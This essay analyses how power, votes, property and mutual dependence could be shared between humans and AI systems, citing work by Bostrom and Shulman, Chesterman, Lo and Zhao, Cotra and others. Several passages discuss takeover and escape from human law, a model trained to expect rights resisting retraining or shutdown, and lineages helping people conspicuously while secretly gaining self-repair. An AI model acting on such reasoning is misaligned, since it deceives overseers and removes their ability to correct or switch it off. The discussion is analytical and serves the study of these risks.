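Power in a trading society belongs mainly to whoever owns what others need. At first that would be the minority of people who own land, power stations and chips. If machines save more and work better than people, power passes to them, and perhaps to a few bosses or the fastest minds among them, without anyone having to seize anything.

People with enough property could run their own lives and make the laws in the places they own, while people without it would be free to refuse any offer but might have nothing else to live on. Machines would have more independence than in any human-led hierarchy, because an AI that can own property and sue doesn't have to obey whoever built it. It would still have to accept limits on copying and improving itself for as long as humans could enforce them. People's freedom from domination would depend on whether the machines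 could set the law aside if they chose to.

At first, machines need land, electricity, and people to maintain their hardware, while people need medicines, goods, and the rent that machines pay. By Emerson's equation, this gives each side some power over the other. People lose some of their power each time machines buy a power station or learn to repair their own servers. Meanwhile, people come to rely more on machines' products and payments.

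## Rights, votes and shared government

Property protects people only while the law recognises it, and lawmakers can change the law. If machines can own land and sue in court, they will have as much at stake as people in tax rates and property rules, and may ask for a say in them. Humans and machines could not elect a common parliament until someone decided how many votes to give a population that can copy itself.

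### Counting the voters

Suppose all eight billion people have a vote, and so do a million machines whose number doubles every month. After 13 months there are 8.19 billion machines, more than there are people. A month later they have two-thirds of the votes, which in many countries is enough to change the constitution. Starting with a thousand machines instead of a million would delay this by only ten months.

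AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) points out that a single company could create very large numbers of digital voters. Exact copies would probably vote alike, so elections would go to whoever could afford the most computers, even if the machines had no ambitions of their own. Bostrom and Shulman conclude in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either give up one person, one vote or regulate the making of minds.

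A limit on copying would let everyone keep an equal vote, but it would have to be tight. If the number of machines may grow by 10% a year, a million become eight billion in 94 years. At 1% a year, it takes about 900 years. Most people would hate such a limit on their own families. In an earlier paper, *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that we would accept one if we could reproduce as fast as software. They imagine people making a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor. In that scenario, governments would soon ration births or make parents post a bond to cover each child's needs.

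Enforcing the limit would be intrusive, because someone would have to check every computer that could run a mind, including private ones. Bostrom and Shulman suggest an AI inspector that searches a computer, reports only whether a crime is taking place and forgets everything else. If a company makes a million illegal copies anyway, letting the copies vote would reward the crime, but denying them the vote would penalise minds that did nothing wrong. Bostrom and Shulman think it could be right to restrict the copies' political power, to remove the incentive to make them.

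Another remedy is to count lineages instead of individuals. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who duplicates themselves might have to share their vote with the duplicates. A mind that made 999 copies would leave itself and each copy with a thousandth of a vote, so copying would not increase its voting power. This is fair while the copies are alike. But after one has run a hospital for twenty years and another has explored the seabed, they may agree on very little and still have only a thousandth of a vote each. Machines would also have almost no influence, since if there were a hundred lineages, they would have a hundred votes against eight billion. If the law gave each lineage more weight, companies would gain by training many slightly different models and registering each as a new lineage.

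Humans and machines could instead elect separate chambers, both of which would have to approve every law. Neither group could then outvote the other, however numerous it became. Switzerland has a similar rule for changing its constitution, which takes a majority of voters and a majority of cantons. The drawback is deadlock. If each chamber approves 60% of proposals and they decide independently, only 36% become law, and whichever side prefers an existing law can keep it by withholding approval for any change. Machines that think a thousand times faster than people would also experience a three-month debate in the human chamber as 250 years. And the machine chamber would still need a rule for counting its own voters, or the lineage that copied itself fastest would control it.

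The constitution could also reserve some decisions for humans, such as who may own the land set aside for them and which laws apply in human towns. Humans could then be outvoted on everything else and still control what matters most to them. But the more decisions it reserves, the more humans look like a ruling caste. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people once used similar claims of privilege to justify oppressing other humans.

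Reserved powers would be unstable too, because eight billion people couldn't force a trillion machines to respect them. Bostrom and Shulman describe "treaty bots", AIs that would permanently enforce an agreement between parties that don't trust each other. The two sides could build the bot together, but this fails if one side can hide a flaw that the other can't find. Alternatively, humans, who would be the less capable side after an intelligence explosion, could build the bot and let the machines inspect it, but this fails if humans can't make a bot good enough for the job.

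### Machines that gain more than people do

Machines might have a strong claim to resources as well as to votes. Shulman and Bostrom use "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", which gains more from every sacrifice than others lose by it. Under a theory that requires us to maximise total welfare, we would have to sacrifice everything to the monster. Nozick meant this as an objection to the theory, but Shulman and Bostrom think people could build such beings.

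They list nine ways to do it. A digital mind might, for example, need much less energy to stay alive. If the energy that supports one person for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would sustain 120 times as much life. On fast hardware, a mind could live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. Its pleasures might also be more intense than ours. Natural selection favored intense pain more strongly than intense pleasure, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chance of having more offspring, while no single meal matters so much. Designers of digital minds needn't copy that imbalance.

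One of the nine ways is to make a great many minds. A commentary, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, argues that counting this among the nine confuses one being that outweighs a human with a crowd that does so together. The objection is fair, and it matters to a doctor choosing which of two patients gets the only dose of a medicine, but it matters less to a government dividing a budget, which also has to consider how many minds there are.

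Suppose a world fund pays $10,000 a year to each of eight billion people, or $80 trillion in all. If machines have an equal claim and double every month as before, the payment drops below $5,000 after 13 months and to about $76 after 20. A digital mind might live well on that, but a person would starve. Sharing the money according to how much good it does would be even worse for people, because almost all of it would go to the minds that are cheapest to run.

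Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide the resources of the future: everything to humans, everything to super-beneficiaries, or 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. For someone who wants the greatest total welfare, the split is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. From an ordinary human point of view, it may be at least 90% as good as giving humans everything, because digital minds could make the world so rich. If total wealth grew a millionfold, 0.01% of it would be a hundred times what exists today, though if it grew less than ten-thousandfold, people would be poorer than they are now. So each side should be willing to give up some chance of getting everything for a better chance of the split. Shulman and Bostrom also say there is a plausible case for leaving humanity a larger share, such as 10%.

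The bargain is hard to keep once machines have nearly everything. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of contented machines that want to keep it and will design their successors to want the same. This raises the same worry as building machines to enjoy serving. Many people would object to engineering children's genes to make them loyal to their elders. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a machine's builder has to give it some preferences, since it may have no natural ones. They add that designers might be able to avoid leaving it with suppressed wishes that conflict with its loyalty. A company would find that hard to guarantee in a system it trains without fully understanding the result. In a later paper, Shulman and Bostrom warn that consent is weak protection when someone has engineered it, because employers could copy one unusually compliant mind into an enormous exploited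 underclass.

### If machines feel nothing

Someone who doubts that machines have any welfare will see little reason to give them 99.99% of everything. Shulman and Bostrom point out that some theories of welfare don't require consciousness. If a life goes well when its preferences are satisfied, and a preference is just something that helps explain how a goal-directed system behaves, then machines could clearly have welfare. They could even have preferences that are very easy to satisfy, such as a preference that at least fourteen stars exist. But few doubters will accept that satisfying such a preference means a machine without feelings is flourishing. Even if it does, the machine needs no resources from us beyond those that keep it running.

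The argument has more force for people who are unsure. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, who gave a median chance of 25 to 30% that AI systems will have some form of "inner experience" within a decade. Let p be the chance that machine welfare matters as much as Shulman and Bostrom suppose. Score each policy from 0 to 1, by the ordinary human standard if machine welfare doesn't matter and by total welfare if it does. Giving everything to humans then scores 1 − p on average, and the split is better if

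0.9 × (1 − p) + p > 1 − p, which gives p > 1/11

So someone should prefer the split only if they put the chance above about 9%. This assumes that the worst result by one standard is as bad as the worst by the other, which many people would dispute. It also assumes the doubter would be satisfied with a very comfortable human population. A doubter who wants as many happy people as possible would lose far more from the split, because 99.99% of the resources would go to machines that might feel nothing.

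For anyone certain that machines feel nothing, the moral argument disappears, but the practical case for sharing to avoid a war remains.

### Two reasons to make something a person

In law, a person is anything that can have its own rights and duties. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, distinguishes two reasons for granting this status. The first is convenience. Companies are legal persons because this makes it easier to trade with them and sue them, and some countries have extended the status to temples and rivers. The second is that someone matters for their own sake, which is why slaves and married women gained recognition after long political struggles.

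Some people want to make AI systems legal persons so that a victim has somebody to sue when a machine causes harm and no human is clearly at fault. Chesterman expects the opposite result, because if a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell the victim to sue the car, which owns nothing. Courts can trace a company's decisions to people, but even a machine's makers may not understand why it acted as it did. Software also doesn't need to be a legal person to make contracts for its owner, who can use it as a tool, like a pen.

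AI Frontiers is more open to the idea. An AI with goals of its own would need money and computing power to pursue them, so the threat of losing these might deter it from breaking the law even if it couldn't feel fear. This would work only if the AI had something a court could take away.

Chesterman finds the moral argument for AI legal personhood unconvincing for now, because no machine has shown evidence of experiencing anything. He concludes that most legal systems could grant it to AI, but that none has to and none currently should.

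Neither reason by itself implies that machines should vote. Companies can own property but can't vote, and children can't vote even though they matter as much as anyone. A legislature could therefore let machines own property, protect them from cruelty, or do both, without first solving the counting problem.

### Laws against machine persons

Some American states are ruling out legal personhood for AI in advance. According to AI Frontiers, bills to do this have been introduced in 12 states since 2022, and four had become law by September 2026, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. AI was a minor concern in the early bills. Idaho passed its law before ChatGPT came out, mainly to keep nature and animals from gaining rights. After a city in Washington state voted for the rights of a river, a state legislator proposed a bill to deny personhood to a list of things that includes AI, the weather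 and astronomical objects.

Newer bills are mostly about AI. Under Tennessee's law, which the bill tracker FastDemocracy dates to April 2026, "person" doesn't include AI, software, computer hardware or any type of machine. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions attempts to run chatbots for office and companies that have appointed robots as chief executives. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill in March by 94 votes to 2. Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, thinks AI should have no more rights than a hammer. Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026) reports that he wants to stop companies from blaming their AI for accidents, which Chesterman also worries about.

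It makes sense to hold companies responsible for their machines whether or not the machines feel anything. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would also declare AI systems "nonsentient", but a vote can't settle whether they are sentient. According to The Regulatory Review, none of these laws or bills has an expiry date or a procedure for reviewing the science. It exaggerates in saying that they close the question permanently, because a legislature can repeal its own laws, but machines that turned out to deserve protection would have no votes with which to press for repeal. A law that expired after ten years unless renewed would meet the sponsors' concern about blame and force lawmakers to reconsider the question. AI Frontiers suggests narrower bans, for example on AI voting, which would deal with the counting problem directly.

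### The dispute over model welfare

AI companies can set rules for how people treat their models before legislatures act. In October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, which took effect on November 12. It covers only extreme cases and leaves users free to lose their temper, write dark fiction or do research. Anthropic says it is very unsure whether its models have moral status, and it says the same in the "constitution" it uses to train them, a document describing how its model Claude should think and behave.

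Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman thinks this is a serious mistake. In *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026), he says that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. He argues that controlling a machine more intelligent than all of humanity will be hard, and may be impossible if its training has led it to expect rights. He wants companies to remove all speculation about consciousness from their training documents, according to CNA's *Microsoft AI chief calls out Anthropic's approach to AI consciousness*. He also warns that an AI able to set its own goals, earn money and own assets would essentially be a new species, and would compete with people for resources (ABC Color, *Directivo de Microsoft alerta contra entrenar la IA*, 2026). He criticised Anthropic's approach again in a podcast interview, covered in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026).

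The ban on cruelty restricts customers and leaves Anthropic free to retrain a model or switch it off. But the training document teaches a model that it may deserve protection, which could change how it reacts to being retrained or switched off. Suleyman could be right about this risk even if he is wrong about consciousness. Developers could test for it by training two otherwise identical models, one with the passages about welfare and one without, and comparing how they respond to being shut down. The passages could instead make a model less likely to resist if, as Salib and Goldstein argue, machines without protection have more reason to do so.

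Suleyman also argues that Claude's remarks about its possible feelings are not independent evidence of consciousness, because its training encourages them. He is right, but by the same reasoning, a model's denials are not independent evidence against consciousness if it was trained to make them.

Part of the conflict might be avoidable. Bostrom and Shulman propose saving copies of early AI systems so that people can compensate them once strict safety measures are no longer necessary. A company could then switch off a model whenever safety required it, and the model could be restored later if it turned out to matter morally.

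### Would human law stay in charge?

Every remedy so far relies on someone who can enforce the law. Chesterman asks whether human law would still be sovereign over machines that can plan far beyond our understanding. Licences, fines and damages work because a state can compel people to obey. A superintelligence might foresee every attempt to restrain it, or persuade the officials in charge not to try. Even less capable machines would be hard to punish. Locking up one copy of a mind achieves little if a thousand others are free, and some groups of machines might willingly sacrifice members for a shared goal.

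Chesterman describes four options that stop short of making machines persons:

- States could reserve legal personality for humans and their institutions.
- They could make it a crime to build self-aware or self-replicating machines.
- They could let machines act for humans in areas such as trading and logistics, but never in their own name.
- An international charter could coordinate the rules as the technology changes, so that no country upset the others by recognising or rejecting machines on its own.

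A criminal ban is the clearest option, but it might drive the work underground or abroad. Letting machines act for humans keeps a human responsible, though that human may have little idea what the machine is doing. All four options are easiest to set up before a superintelligence exists. Afterwards, a machine trained to respect the law might go on obeying it, much as Sparrow's AI executive would follow our instructions only while it was willing. Courts could enforce the law against it with help from other machines, but those machines would have a large say in which rulings to enforce. Chesterman suggests that we may eventually have to ask whether machines recognise us.

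### Coalitions instead of a state

Humans and machines might live together without a shared government. In *A World of Views*, Veitas and Weinbaum (2014) imagine a society of humans, cyborgs, AI systems, organisations and perhaps enhanced apes and dolphins, with no nation states. Its members group themselves by worldview, meaning their beliefs, values and ways of doing things, and can belong to several groups at once. They form coalitions for particular purposes and dissolve them afterwards. For example, anyone who wants to send astronauts to Mars can start or join a project and contribute money or skill, instead of asking a government to spend taxes on it.

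Veitas and Weinbaum take open-source software as an example. Eight programmers started the Apache web server in 1995, and by 2013 it served about half of the world's websites. Many such projects fail, but a failure does little harm and anyone can build on a success. Veitas and Weinbaum argue that a society organised this way could benefit from shocks, while a hierarchy can be paralysed if the people at the top fail.

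The counting problem disappears because there is no general election. Ten billion copies of a machine could form as many coalitions as they liked without outvoting anybody. But a coalition can do only what its members' resources allow, so those who own the most would achieve the most. Veitas and Weinbaum say the common rules would coordinate dealings between members but would not impose values such as protecting the weak from the powerful. If a coalition of machines wanted the river that supplies a human town, the town would have to bargain or find allies.

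Abundance is supposed to prevent such conflicts. Veitas and Weinbaum expect food, energy, health care and physical safety to become so plentiful that survival is taken for granted. People and machines would then make choices mainly to express themselves, as people began to do with clothes once keeping warm was easy. This could begin before abundance is complete, as long as aggressive competition no longer makes economic or political sense.

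A population that doubles every month, however, would use up a thousandfold surplus in ten months. Lasting abundance therefore requires a limit on copying, and someone would have to enforce it even on coalitions that had never agreed to it. Veitas and Weinbaum want a common platform to maintain the conditions of abundance, but whoever ran it would have much of the power of the governments they hope to replace.

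### Who would govern whom

In a shared government, whoever writes the rules for counting votes has a great deal of power. Humans would probably write the first version, under pressure from companies that could profit by creating voters. But after an intelligence explosion, machines would decide whether anyone enforced those rules. In a World of Views, those with more resources would have more power.

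Humans and machines would each decide some things alone and bargain over the rest. People could run their own towns and veto some laws, but they could no longer choose society's direction by themselves. Machines would gain protections that no owner could cancel, and in return would accept limits on copying themselves. This arrangement could protect both sides from domination better than a chain of command or a single ruler would, because each could contest the other's decisions and help vote a government out. But that protection would be secure only if nobody could overturn the constitution at will, and superintelligent machines probably could if they were a large majority.

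Votes and rights don't change who depends on whom, just as the ban on unfair dismissal didn't in the mill town. People with their own legislative chamber might still depend on machines for food and medicine, while machines would need people only to approve new laws. That approval would matter only to machines that wanted to act lawfully.

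## When machines need people and when they stop

In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter printed in a Christchurch, New Zealand, newspaper in 1863, the English writer Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day rule the Earth and would probably treat people kindly. He expected humans to become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. He reasoned that people are mostly kind to their animals and depend on them, and that machines would likewise depend on people to feed them, care for them when they were sick and build their young.

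Butler saw that this might not last, because machines would depend entirely on people only until they could reproduce by themselves, which he thought was a long way off. He didn't want people to rely on the machines' kindness in the meantime, and his letter ends by urging people to destroy every machine immediately. Nine years later, his novel *Erewhon* repeated the argument more cautiously. In the novel, machines depend on people only "in a great measure" and rule them "with a rod of iron".

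The comparison with animals is not very reassuring. People need hens for their eggs, and keep huge numbers of them in cages. A stronger party that needs a weaker one has a reason to keep it alive and productive, but can sometimes do so without treating it kindly.

### Helping as insurance

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) tests Butler's conjecture with a model of natural selection. Lo and Zhao ask whether machines that help people would leave more successors than machines that don't, rather than whether a machine that depends on people would decide to be kind.

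The individuals in the model are the AI instances in a lineage. Each instance is a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a standard AI model. A machine generation is one cycle of training and deployment, roughly three months to a year. In each generation, an instance either spends everything it earns on making more instances or gives up part of its earnings to do something useful for people, such as running a public-health service. Lo and Zhao call the second choice "aligned" behaviour, regardless of the machine's goals.

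A machine lineage that helps people seems likely to lose out to lineages that don't. If it keeps people healthy, that includes the data-centre engineers who maintain its rivals' computers as well as its own, so the rivals benefit without using any of their own resources. Helping people may therefore not spread among machines, even if all of them would die out without people.

Helping people can still benefit a lineage, because all its instances can fail together. A fault in their shared weights, a power shortage or a coordinated shutdown could stop them all at once. People may then have to restore them, and may prefer to restore the ones that had been useful. Helping would then work like insurance, since it takes a little effort in ordinary times and improves the lineage's chance of being restored after a disaster.

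Suppose an instance uses 10% of its resources when it helps people, and after a failure people restore every instance that was helping and no others. Three lineages would then fare differently over 100 generations that include two failures. A lineage that never helps grows fastest until the first failure, which wipes it out. A lineage whose instances all help survives both failures intact, but leaves 10% fewer successors in each of the other 98 generations. If a fifth of a lineage's instances help, it loses only 2% of its successors in ordinary generations. Each failure destroys four-fifths of it, yet it ends up about 170 times as large as the lineage whose instances all help.

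### How much help selection favours

If people offer only restoration, Lo and Zhao find that selection favours this share of aligned behaviour:

p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)a/r, where r = 2s − 1

A result below 0 counts as 0, and a result above 1 counts as 1. Here p is the chance of a failure in each generation, and c is the fraction of its resources an instance gives up by helping. People restore a helpful instance with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s, so s measures their accuracy and r is the advantage a helpful instance has. The ratio a is the machines' power to restore themselves divided by people's power to restore them.

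The term p/c is the value of the insurance, which rises when failures are common and helping is a small burden. The formula then subtracts an amount for the unhelpful machines that people restore by mistake and another for the machines' own ability to recover. If people restore machines at random, s is one half and selection favours no helping.

The table shows the results when failures strike 2% of generations and helping costs 10%.

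| Accuracy (s) | Self-repair (a) | Aligned share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 15% |
| 90% | 0 | 8% |
| 85% | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 9% |
| 95% | 0.1 | 4% |
| 95% | Above about 0.13 | 0 |

Machines would therefore stop helping people long before they could manage without people. At 95% accuracy, they would stop once they were about 13% as good at restoring themselves as people are at restoring them. Perfect accuracy would raise that threshold only to about 20%.

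More reliable machines would also have less reason to help. If failures were a quarter as common, with p at 0.005, selection would favour not helping at 95% accuracy, even among machines that couldn't restore themselves. After an intelligence explosion, machines would probably be both more reliable and better at repairs.

People could do much better by also rewarding helpful machines in ordinary times, with extra data, hardware or money. Let B be the reward as a fraction of what a machine ordinarily earns. Helping pays for itself when

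r × B ≥ c

This resembles Hamilton's rule for helping relatives, with accuracy in place of kinship. At 95% accuracy and a cost of 10%, a reward of about 11% is enough for selection to favour full alignment, however well machines can repair themselves. If they could not repair themselves, even a 5% reward would raise the aligned share from 15% to 31%.

But the reward has to grow with the machines' income. If machines came to produce a thousand times as much as people do, a reward of 11% of their output would be 110 times everything people produce. People could pay it only if they still owned a large part of the machines' economy.

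### Enough help for people to survive

A little help may not be enough to keep humanity going. In the model, the human population grows at the rate

g + E × (f × b − (1 − f) × d)

where g is its growth rate without machines, f is the aligned share, b is the benefit of aligned activity and d is the damage from self-directed activity. E is how strongly machines affect people, and it rises as machines become more numerous relative to humans.

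If E can rise without limit, people need the aligned share to be above d/(b + d), which is one half when the benefit and the damage are equally strong. The 15% in the table would be enough only if the benefit from aligned activity were nearly six times as strong as the damage from self-directed activity. If E has a limit, people need somewhat less help, because their own growth can make up for part of the damage.

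Lo and Zhao work out what happens if machines could outgrow humans even without human help. When the aligned share stays above the required level, both populations keep growing. When it stays below that level, the machine population keeps growing while the human population shrinks towards zero. Selection can therefore keep machines moderately helpful even as humanity dies out.

Machines need very little self-repair to keep growing in number without people. Suppose a lineage of machines grows by half in an ordinary generation, and one generation in twenty brings a failure. The lineage can keep growing on its own if it saves about one instance in 2,000 from each failure. It would still benefit greatly from human help, but it would no longer need people to survive.

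### How the incentive wears away

A lineage might protect itself instead of relying on people to restore it. At 95% accuracy, an instance that spends a tenth of its resources on helping people raises its chance of restoration from 5% to 95%. If spending that tenth on spare generators and repair robots would protect it better, selection favours doing so. The aligned share drops to zero as soon as self-repair offers better protection, rather than declining gradually.

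The incentive can also fade without any new technology. If people can restore only a fixed number of machines after a failure, each machine gets less help on average as the number of machines grows. The machines' own power of repair stays the same, so *a* rises in proportion to their number. If *a* starts at 0.01, the aligned share is about 13%. With ten times as many machines, the share falls to about 4%, and with about 13 times as many it is zero. A population that grows by half each generation would reach that size in seven generations, or about two to seven years.

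Some kinds of help don't run short in this way. A software patch can fix a million copies as easily as one, so the shortage mainly affects repairs to hardware and power supplies.

People may also stop distinguishing between helpful and unhelpful machines, because checking takes effort and helpful machines benefit everyone, including people who never check. Suppose some people check and choose which machines to restore with 95% accuracy, while the rest choose at random. With the failure rate and cost used in the table, selection does not favour any alignment unless at least 79% of people check.

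In the model, checking is a burden, so people who check leave fewer descendants than people who don't. Checking eventually dies out unless the people who do it keep some of the benefit for themselves, and even then it can spread only once enough people already do it.

This part of the model is the least convincing because it treats checking as an inherited trait. People can change their habits within their own lifetimes, and a government can pay inspectors out of taxes. People would still have to agree to pay for the inspections, but societies have some experience solving that kind of problem.

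### When machines depend on people completely

The outlook for people is better if machines can't restore themselves at all. Suppose the machines are mostly self-directed, and the human population shrinks as they multiply. With fewer people to restore machines, each failure destroys a larger part of the machine population. The remaining machines do less damage, human numbers recover, and eventually the machines multiply again. Lo and Zhao prove that the human population can't dwindle to nothing in this case, provided there is a limit to how strongly machines can affect people.

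This part of the model is closest to Butler's conjecture, but it doesn't require the machines to be kind, because they collapse whenever they harm too many of the people who repair them. The equations also allow a population to fall to a millionth of its former size and recover. A millionth of humanity is about 8,000 people, who might be too scattered to find one another or run a power station.

If machines can repair themselves to some extent, the outcome can depend on which of two processes is faster. In one, a growing human population can restore more machines, which makes helping people more valuable to the machines, and their help lets the population grow further. In the other, the machines multiply and any damage they do becomes more serious.

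Lo and Zhao simulated this race 1,000 times with the same starting conditions and different random failures. People won within ten human generations in 52% of the runs. Early failures helped people by giving them time to grow in number. In one run that people won, five failures struck during the first human generation. In one that they lost, only one struck, so the machines multiplied before there were enough people to make helping worthwhile.

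### How far to trust the model

Nobody knows the real values of these quantities. Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 combinations from illustrative ranges, all with no self-repair. In 2.4% of them, the aligned share was high enough for humans to survive. Adding a 20% reward in ordinary times raised this to 36.4%. Because the ranges are guesses, these figures are not probabilities of survival, but they suggest that rewards in ordinary times would protect people better than the promise of rescue.

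The failure rate is especially uncertain because there is no record of an event that destroyed every AI instance without people restoring them. Developers keep backup copies of weights, so a lineage can stop running without being lost. Somebody would still have to repair the computers and turn the power back on, and people are valuable as insurance in the model only if machines would find it difficult to do this themselves.

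The model also assumes that the instances in a lineage choose independently, so some can help people while others work on the lineage's growth. But copies of one AI model tend to behave alike. If they all make the same choice in each generation, the best strategy is either always to help or never to help. With the numbers in the table and no self-repair, always helping is the better strategy only if people are more than 99.4% accurate. At 95% accuracy, the aligned share would be zero instead of 15%.

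Accuracy might also fall when it matters most, because the more people rely on machines in ordinary times, the less selective they can be in an emergency. If a failure stopped the AI systems that run the hospitals and the electricity grid, people would probably bring back whichever system could restore power soonest, even if it had done little for them before.

Machines in the model don't plan ahead, but real ones might. A lineage that understood the arrangement could help people conspicuously for as long as it needed them, while also developing the ability to repair itself. Or it could make itself so important to the grid that people would have to restore it first.

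Selection may also be slow. In some of the simulations, machines that started out very helpful took 600 to 2,200 generations to settle near the share that selection favoured. At two generations a year, that is 300 to 1,100 years, and people might mistake the delay for lasting goodwill. If an intelligence explosion shortened a generation to a day, the same change would take two to six years.

### When machines could manage alone

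The model's results depend heavily on self-repair, so it matters how soon machines will be capable of it. In a January 2026 blog post, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, proposed watching for a "self-sufficient" AI population, one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would have to maintain its power stations and buildings, mine quartz, turn the quartz into silicon and chips, and build the robots that do all this.

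In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not become self-sufficient within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, gives this less than a 10% chance of happening within twenty years. His median forecast is fifty years, and he allows a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee's case rests mainly on how slowly physical machines improve and spread. Six years before the debate, he wrote about small delivery robots that worked well and looked ready to appear everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since, but the robots still aren't everywhere. A humanoid robot would be of little use if a motor in its elbow wore out every week, whereas a human body can work for decades and heals when cut. Lee also points to knowledge that nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines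 and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their AI than by their hardware. Factories already make thousands of humanoid robots a year, and better AI could make these robots far more useful. Companies have a strong reason to train AI to do the skilled work in chip factories, because a chip shortage is holding them back. Very capable machines might also learn the work by trial and error, or invent something better than today's robots, such as microscopic machines that copy themselves.

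An intelligence explosion would favour Cotra's side of the argument, since it would quickly supply the intelligence needed. It would help less with worn motors and the time it takes to build factories. But machines could lose their reason to help people many years before they become self-sufficient. In the example from Lo and Zhao's model, this happens when machines are 13% as good as people at repairs.

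Machines might also control people while still needing them. Lee can imagine a society in which an AI makes all the important decisions, and people wear cameras and earpieces so it can tell them what to do. He thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can replace everyone, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. Butler had already complained that more people every day were "bound down as slaves" to tend machines.

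Cotra suggests that such an AI population might need only a few thousand people. Lee thinks it would need far more, perhaps tens of millions, because someone has to be at each remote mine or telephone pole to do the last 1% of the work. But even 50 million people are less than 1% of humanity. The machines would have a reason to keep those people alive and working, but that reason wouldn't apply to everyone else.

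Whether machines can sustain themselves without people matters most for the risk of human extinction. As Cotra points out, machines that killed everyone while they still needed people would also destroy themselves. This dependence gives people some protection from extinction, at least if the machines understand it, but no protection from being ruled by them.

### Conditional mutualism

In *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, Chakraborty (2026) treats mutual need as something people should design and maintain. Chakraborty argues that obedience is a poor basis for living with machines that learn, plan and act in the physical world, because people's orders are often incomplete or contradictory and a machine that follows them literally can be dangerous.

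As an alternative, he proposes "conditional mutualism under governance". In biology, mutualism is a relationship that benefits both species, such as the one between cleaner fish and the predators they clean. Machines would give people memory, prediction and physical help, and people would give machines data, energy, maintenance and legal permission to operate. The relationship is conditional because it can turn into exploitation if either side shifts its burdens onto the other. Institutions therefore have to keep it fair and make sure people can reverse it.

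Chakraborty gives society a score:

J = αS + βU + γR + δD − λC

S stands for safety, U for mutual usefulness, R for reversibility, D for the machines' freedom to develop and C for conflict. The Greek letters are the weights on these terms. In this model, society moves in whichever direction raises J fastest. If governance and other restraints are strong enough relative to the influence humans and machines have on each other, society settles into the same stable state wherever it starts.

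In his simulations, moderate governance produces a coexistence index of 0.991, close to the best possible. Without governance, the index falls to 0.320 and machines dominate people. With too much governance, it falls to 0.352 because the machines can't develop enough to be useful. Lo and Zhao likewise find that human control can favour helpful machines but can also backfire, and that its effects may fade once the control ends.

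The outcome also depends on the starting point. Of 1,225 combinations of machine development and governance, about 53% led to coexistence, 41% to domination by AI and 7% to a stable state with little benefit for anyone. Domination followed when machines were already highly developed at the start. They would be highly developed after an intelligence explosion, so any plan to arrange mutualism at that point may fail.

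The theory does not easily explain why mutualism would last. It assumes that society always moves towards a higher score, so no company or machine can gain by making the whole worse. Lo and Zhao's model is about cases where one can. The proof of stability also can't apply to the simulations, because it describes a society with only one possible end state and the simulations have three.

His measure of reciprocity also scores one-sided relationships too high. It averages how well machines meet people's needs and how well people meet the machines' needs. If machines provide everything people want and people provide nothing in return, the score is about 0.5 out of 1. By Emerson's equation, the machines would have all the power in that relationship.

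Even so, Chakraborty includes harms that a model of population growth leaves out. An AI companion might be physically safe and still exploit a lonely person or weaken their judgment, without necessarily reducing the number of humans. His emphasis on reversibility is also useful, since people can correct a bad arrangement only if they can still leave it. The theory is more useful for describing a good relationship between humans and machines than for judging whether to expect one.

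### Whoever does the repairs

As long as machines can't restore themselves, the engineers, power companies and data centre owners who can restore them have power over them. Most people have little of this power unless they can influence those groups. If the repairers acted together, like a union, they could bargain even with machines far cleverer than themselves. But machines could look for better terms elsewhere, and a country that refused to repair them would risk losing their services to one that agreed.

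Machines in this relationship run their own affairs in ordinary times. In the example with 95% accuracy and no self-repair, 85% of their behaviour serves their own growth. People can't give them orders but can decide which of them to bring back after a failure. A lineage that may need rescue is not free by the test of domination, because its rescuers could refuse. People who rely on these machines for food or medicine are not free either.

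People and machines need each other at first, but machines can become independent faster. A lineage of machines might become able to repair itself without human help within a few machine generations, while people who have let machines run their farms and hospitals would need many years to train human workers to replace them.

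## What decides which structure forms and whether it lasts

If machines stop needing people within a few machine generations, people will have to live with whatever arrangement exists by then. It could be a single ruler, a few rival powers or many machines that nobody controls. Much depends on whether one machine, company or government gets far enough ahead to dominate the others, and on whether anyone can undo the result.

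### The singleton hypothesis

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) describes a singleton as stopping threats to its rule and controlling the main features of its territory, such as taxes and who gets which land. He thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one, and calls this the singleton hypothesis.

A singleton could be a machine, a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship. It doesn't need a single mind, as Bostrom (1998) explained on a mailing list. In one of his examples, nobody is in charge, but everyone follows a moral code that tells them to favour others who follow it. Suppose that keeping the code costs a trader 2 units a year and brings in 10 units if everyone else keeps it, or proportionally less if fewer do. Joining is profitable once more than 20% of the others keep the code. After that, each new member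 gives the rest more reason to join, until the loss from refusing is too large for almost anyone to bear.

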